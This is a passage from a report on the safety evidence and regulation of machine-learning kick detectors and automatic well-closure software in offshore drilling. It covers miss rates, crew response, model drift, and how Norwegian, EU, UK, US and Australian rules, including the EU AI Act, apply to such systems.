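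The safety argument must add up the volumes that enter the well before the alarm, during the driller's response and while the preventer closes. At an inflow of 100 litres a minute, 0.5 m³ has entered when the alarm sounds. If the driller takes three minutes to respond and the preventer takes one minute to close, another 0.4 m³ enters, for a total of 0.9 m³. With a 10-barrel pit alarm, the total would be about 2 m³. Both totals are a little low, because the inflow speeds up once the pumps stop.

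An advisory detector doesn't need a miss probability of 0.1%, since the crew still has its other alarms. Suppose the crew alone responds too late to 10% of kicks. If the detector catches 90% of those in time, the share of late responses falls to 1%. But the kicks that crews miss may be slow ones that are also hard for software to detect. If the detector catches only half of the kicks the crew misses, and the crew becomes less attentive and misses 30%, the share rises to 15% and the rig is less safe than it was without the detector.

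The most important test therefore compares crews with and without the detector on the same simulated kicks. High recall for the model alone cannot replace this test. The test should include some kicks that the detector misses, to see whether the drillers still notice them.

### Checking the model after release

Model drift is a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. Markussen and colleagues call it model deterioration and list changes in equipment, staff skills and operating procedures among its causes. Lootz and colleagues contrast drift with traditional hazards, which stay fairly stable once a company has dealt with them, as long as the surroundings don't change.

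Real kicks are too rare to reveal quickly that a detector's performance has drifted. A fleet of 20 rigs drilling all year would have about 30 kicks. If the detector's recall fell from 95% to 80%, expected misses would rise from 1.5 to 6 a year, so the company might need most of a year to notice. A rise in false alarms can show up within weeks, but a flow meter that starts to read low makes the detector raise fewer alarms.

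A company can look for that problem by regularly testing the whole chain. Crews already hold drills in which a supervisor simulates a gain in the pits. If the supervisor pumps a known extra volume past the flow meter, the drill also tests the sensor, the software and the display. The company can also check every day that each input is within the range of the training data, and stop relying on the detector when one is not.

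The DNV report suggests continuous learning as one way to limit deterioration. If a safety-related alarm learns this way, however, the model in use is no longer the one that the company qualified. It would be safer to retrain a copy, repeat the acceptance tests and release it as a new version. In its 2025 letter, Havtil applied the existing maintenance rules to AI, so companies need a programme that finds and corrects errors and bias in a model throughout its life.

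### If the software closes the well

When the software can close the well itself, a false alarm can cause a needless closure. The safety claim must then also cover the resulting harm, including stuck pipe and fractured rock. The evidence must show that late or missing data cannot start the closing sequence, that the blowout preventer closes on a suitable part of the pipe, and that the driller has time to stop a mistaken closure.

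The way the software combines its signals also affects how many kicks it misses and how often it closes the well unnecessarily. Suppose a learned model and a simple flow check each miss 10% of kicks, independently of each other. If both must detect a kick before the software closes the well, there are fewer false closures, but the system misses 19% of kicks. If either is enough, the system misses only 1%, but a false alarm from either one closes the well.

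Markussen and colleagues suggest starting cautiously, by adding AI activation to safety functions that only a person can activate today. The model could send a request to a conventional, certified closing system but could not block the driller or another alarm. If the model missed a kick, the rig would be about as safe as before, as long as the crew stayed alert. The company could then focus its evidence on false closures, which it can measure in months.

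If the company relies on the automatic closure to justify a smaller crew or a narrower pressure margin, it loses that advantage and has to show how often the system misses kicks. If it claims SIL 2 for the whole function, the allowed failure probability is below 1%, including failures of the sensors and the preventer. Testing the model alone to that level would take about 300 kicks, and the company would still have to meet the standard's requirements for software development.

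### Five sets of rules

Regulators differ in what they ask for and in when they check it.

| Place | Main duty | Outside check | How a kick detector comes under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Qualify new technology against criteria that fit its use | Havtil's audits, often after installation | Section 9 covers advice as well as control |
| EU | Meet the AI Act's requirements if the system is high-risk | Market surveillance authorities | Depends on its function, the type of well and the user |
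| UK | Produce a safety case, a document showing how the installation controls major accident risks | The regulator accepts it before operation; independent verifiers check safety-critical parts | Those parts can include computer programs |
| US | Follow detailed equipment rules and run a safety management programme | BSEE approves drilling permits and departures from prescribed equipment | Some wells need real-time monitoring, but the rules set no minimum recall for a detector |
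| Australia | Produce a safety case for the facility and a management plan for the well | The regulator, NOPSEMA, accepts both before the work starts | Through the risks and controls that the documents describe |

The UK's 2015 safety case regulations come closest to requiring independent validation. Their definition of safety-critical elements includes computer programs for which one purpose is to prevent or limit a major accident. On a plain reading, that covers a kick detector even if it only gives advice. However, the quality of the check depends on the verifier, who could accept a factory test that involves no driller.

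In the UK and Australia, the regulator sees the safety argument before operations begin. But a safety case covers a whole installation, and a company may consider a software update too small to require revising it. Norway's section 9 applies directly to the new technology, but the company judges its own evidence unless it is audited, which is how Novos could come into wider use for years without being fully qualified. US rules specify which equipment a rig must have more clearly than how well its software must work.

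### Would the EU AI Act count drilling software as high-risk?

Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it does not mention oil. Lootz and colleagues expected AI in the offshore industry to count as high-risk because they read the Act's definition of critical infrastructure more broadly, as covering energy production, transport and distribution.

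The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which appeared after Lootz and colleagues had written their paper, narrow the category further. To qualify, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and its user must be a company that a member state has designated as a critical entity. The draft includes natural gas production but explicitly excludes oil production. It also excludes software that only informs people or optimises performance.

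A drilling-speed optimiser would therefore fall outside Annex III. A system that closes a gas well would probably fall inside if a designated company uses it, since the draft lists software that triggers a safe stop. The same system on an oil well would fall outside, although the physical danger could be just as great. The draft gives no rule for fields that produce both oil and gas. It also leaves unclear whether an exploration well is part of the "supply" of gas, and who counts as the user when a drilling contractor runs the software for a designated gas producer.

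An advisory kick detector is the hardest case to classify. In its draft, the European Commission includes software that detects situations that may directly lead to harm. One of its high-risk examples is software that looks for anomalies in an electricity grid and supports decisions about shutdowns. But software that warns grid operators of possible outages is not high-risk in another example, because it is only one of several precautions. The same reasoning could apply to a kick detector on a rig with conventional alarms and a blowout preventer, since the Commission tells companies to take backup systems into account.

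The DNV report interpreted the Act more broadly than the draft does. In the report's interpretation, any AI system able to interrupt gas deliveries would be high-risk, while advisory systems might fall into a grey area because the Act exempts merely preparatory tasks. The draft removes most of that exemption. It does not count software that gives a specific recommendation about a case as preparatory, so an advisory detector that met the other conditions could not be exempt on that ground.

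A July 2026 amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property. A kick detector easily fits this wording. The definition still covers components whose failure endangers people or property, which makes it wider than the draft guidelines' focus on direct protection. The draft is not binding, but Jones Day expects the guidelines to become a benchmark for the authorities (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

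AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by EU product law, such as machinery or equipment for explosive atmospheres. This applies only in part offshore, because the laws on both kinds of product exclude equipment on mobile offshore units. On the current wording, Havtil's staff were right about some systems that act directly on gas wells, but their expectation is too broad for offshore AI as a whole.

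Norway is also outside the EU, so the Act binds companies there only as far as Norway adopts it through the European Economic Area agreement, and the Norwegian government has traditionally held that the agreement does not extend to the continental shelf.

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that Annex III systems already in use before the December 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. A company that installs a detector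 before that date may therefore never have to meet the high-risk requirements.

### Whether existing rules are enough

Havtil has a good case for its view that its regulations are technology-neutral and apply to AI as they stand. Section 9 covers oil wells and advisory software, both of which Annex III may leave out. Other Norwegian rules already require independent barriers, training, maintenance and documentation. Lootz and colleagues cite a 2013 government-commissioned evaluation that found the Norwegian system had coped well with major technological change and recommended keeping rules based on function and linked to industry standards.

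That evaluation came before most of the models described here, and the link to industry standards is now the weak point. Section 9 calls for representative criteria but doesn't specify a number of kicks, a false alarm limit or a test for drift, and the procedure it recommends was designed mainly for hardware. Markussen and colleagues found no standard or guideline specific to the safe use of AI in petroleum. They recommend that companies write one together so that each doesn't have to invent its own criteria.

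Offshore Norge's *Recommended practice for qualification of new technology and barrier elements* already applies section 9 to the barriers in a well. A similar guideline for drilling models could specify the test conditions and the figures that a company has to report. Havtil has left room for this in its letter, where it describes the knowledge base as weak, calls for precaution and promises to consider references to new standards.

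The existing rules are broad enough, but they need more specific criteria and earlier checks. A new law would not supply the missing data on kicks.

### The evidence and the published record

Published studies of kick and stuck-pipe models contain only part of what a safety argument needs.

| Evidence required | Why the argument needs it | Does published work normally supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use and its limits | Shows which wells and operations the claim covers | Partly; readers often have to infer it from the data |
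| Held-out well tests | Show whether the model works on a new well | Sometimes |
| Hundreds of independent real kicks | Support a miss probability near 1% | No |
| False alarms per rig-day, by operation | Show whether crews can live with the alarm | Rarely |
| Volume of inflow at the alarm | Shows whether the warning comes in time | Rarely |
| Tests with faulty or missing data | Show what happens when a sensor fails | Rarely |
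| Driller response with and without the model | Shows whether the crew and software together do better | Rarely |
| Analysis of shared failures | Shows whether the other barriers are independent | Rarely |
| Version records and monitoring for drift | Show that the evidence still applies to the software in use | Rarely |
| Prospective field trial | Tests the system under live conditions | Rarely; the Shell trial included one detected kick |
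| Independent validation | Reduces the influence of developers and vendors | Rarely for drilling; more often for gas leak detectors |
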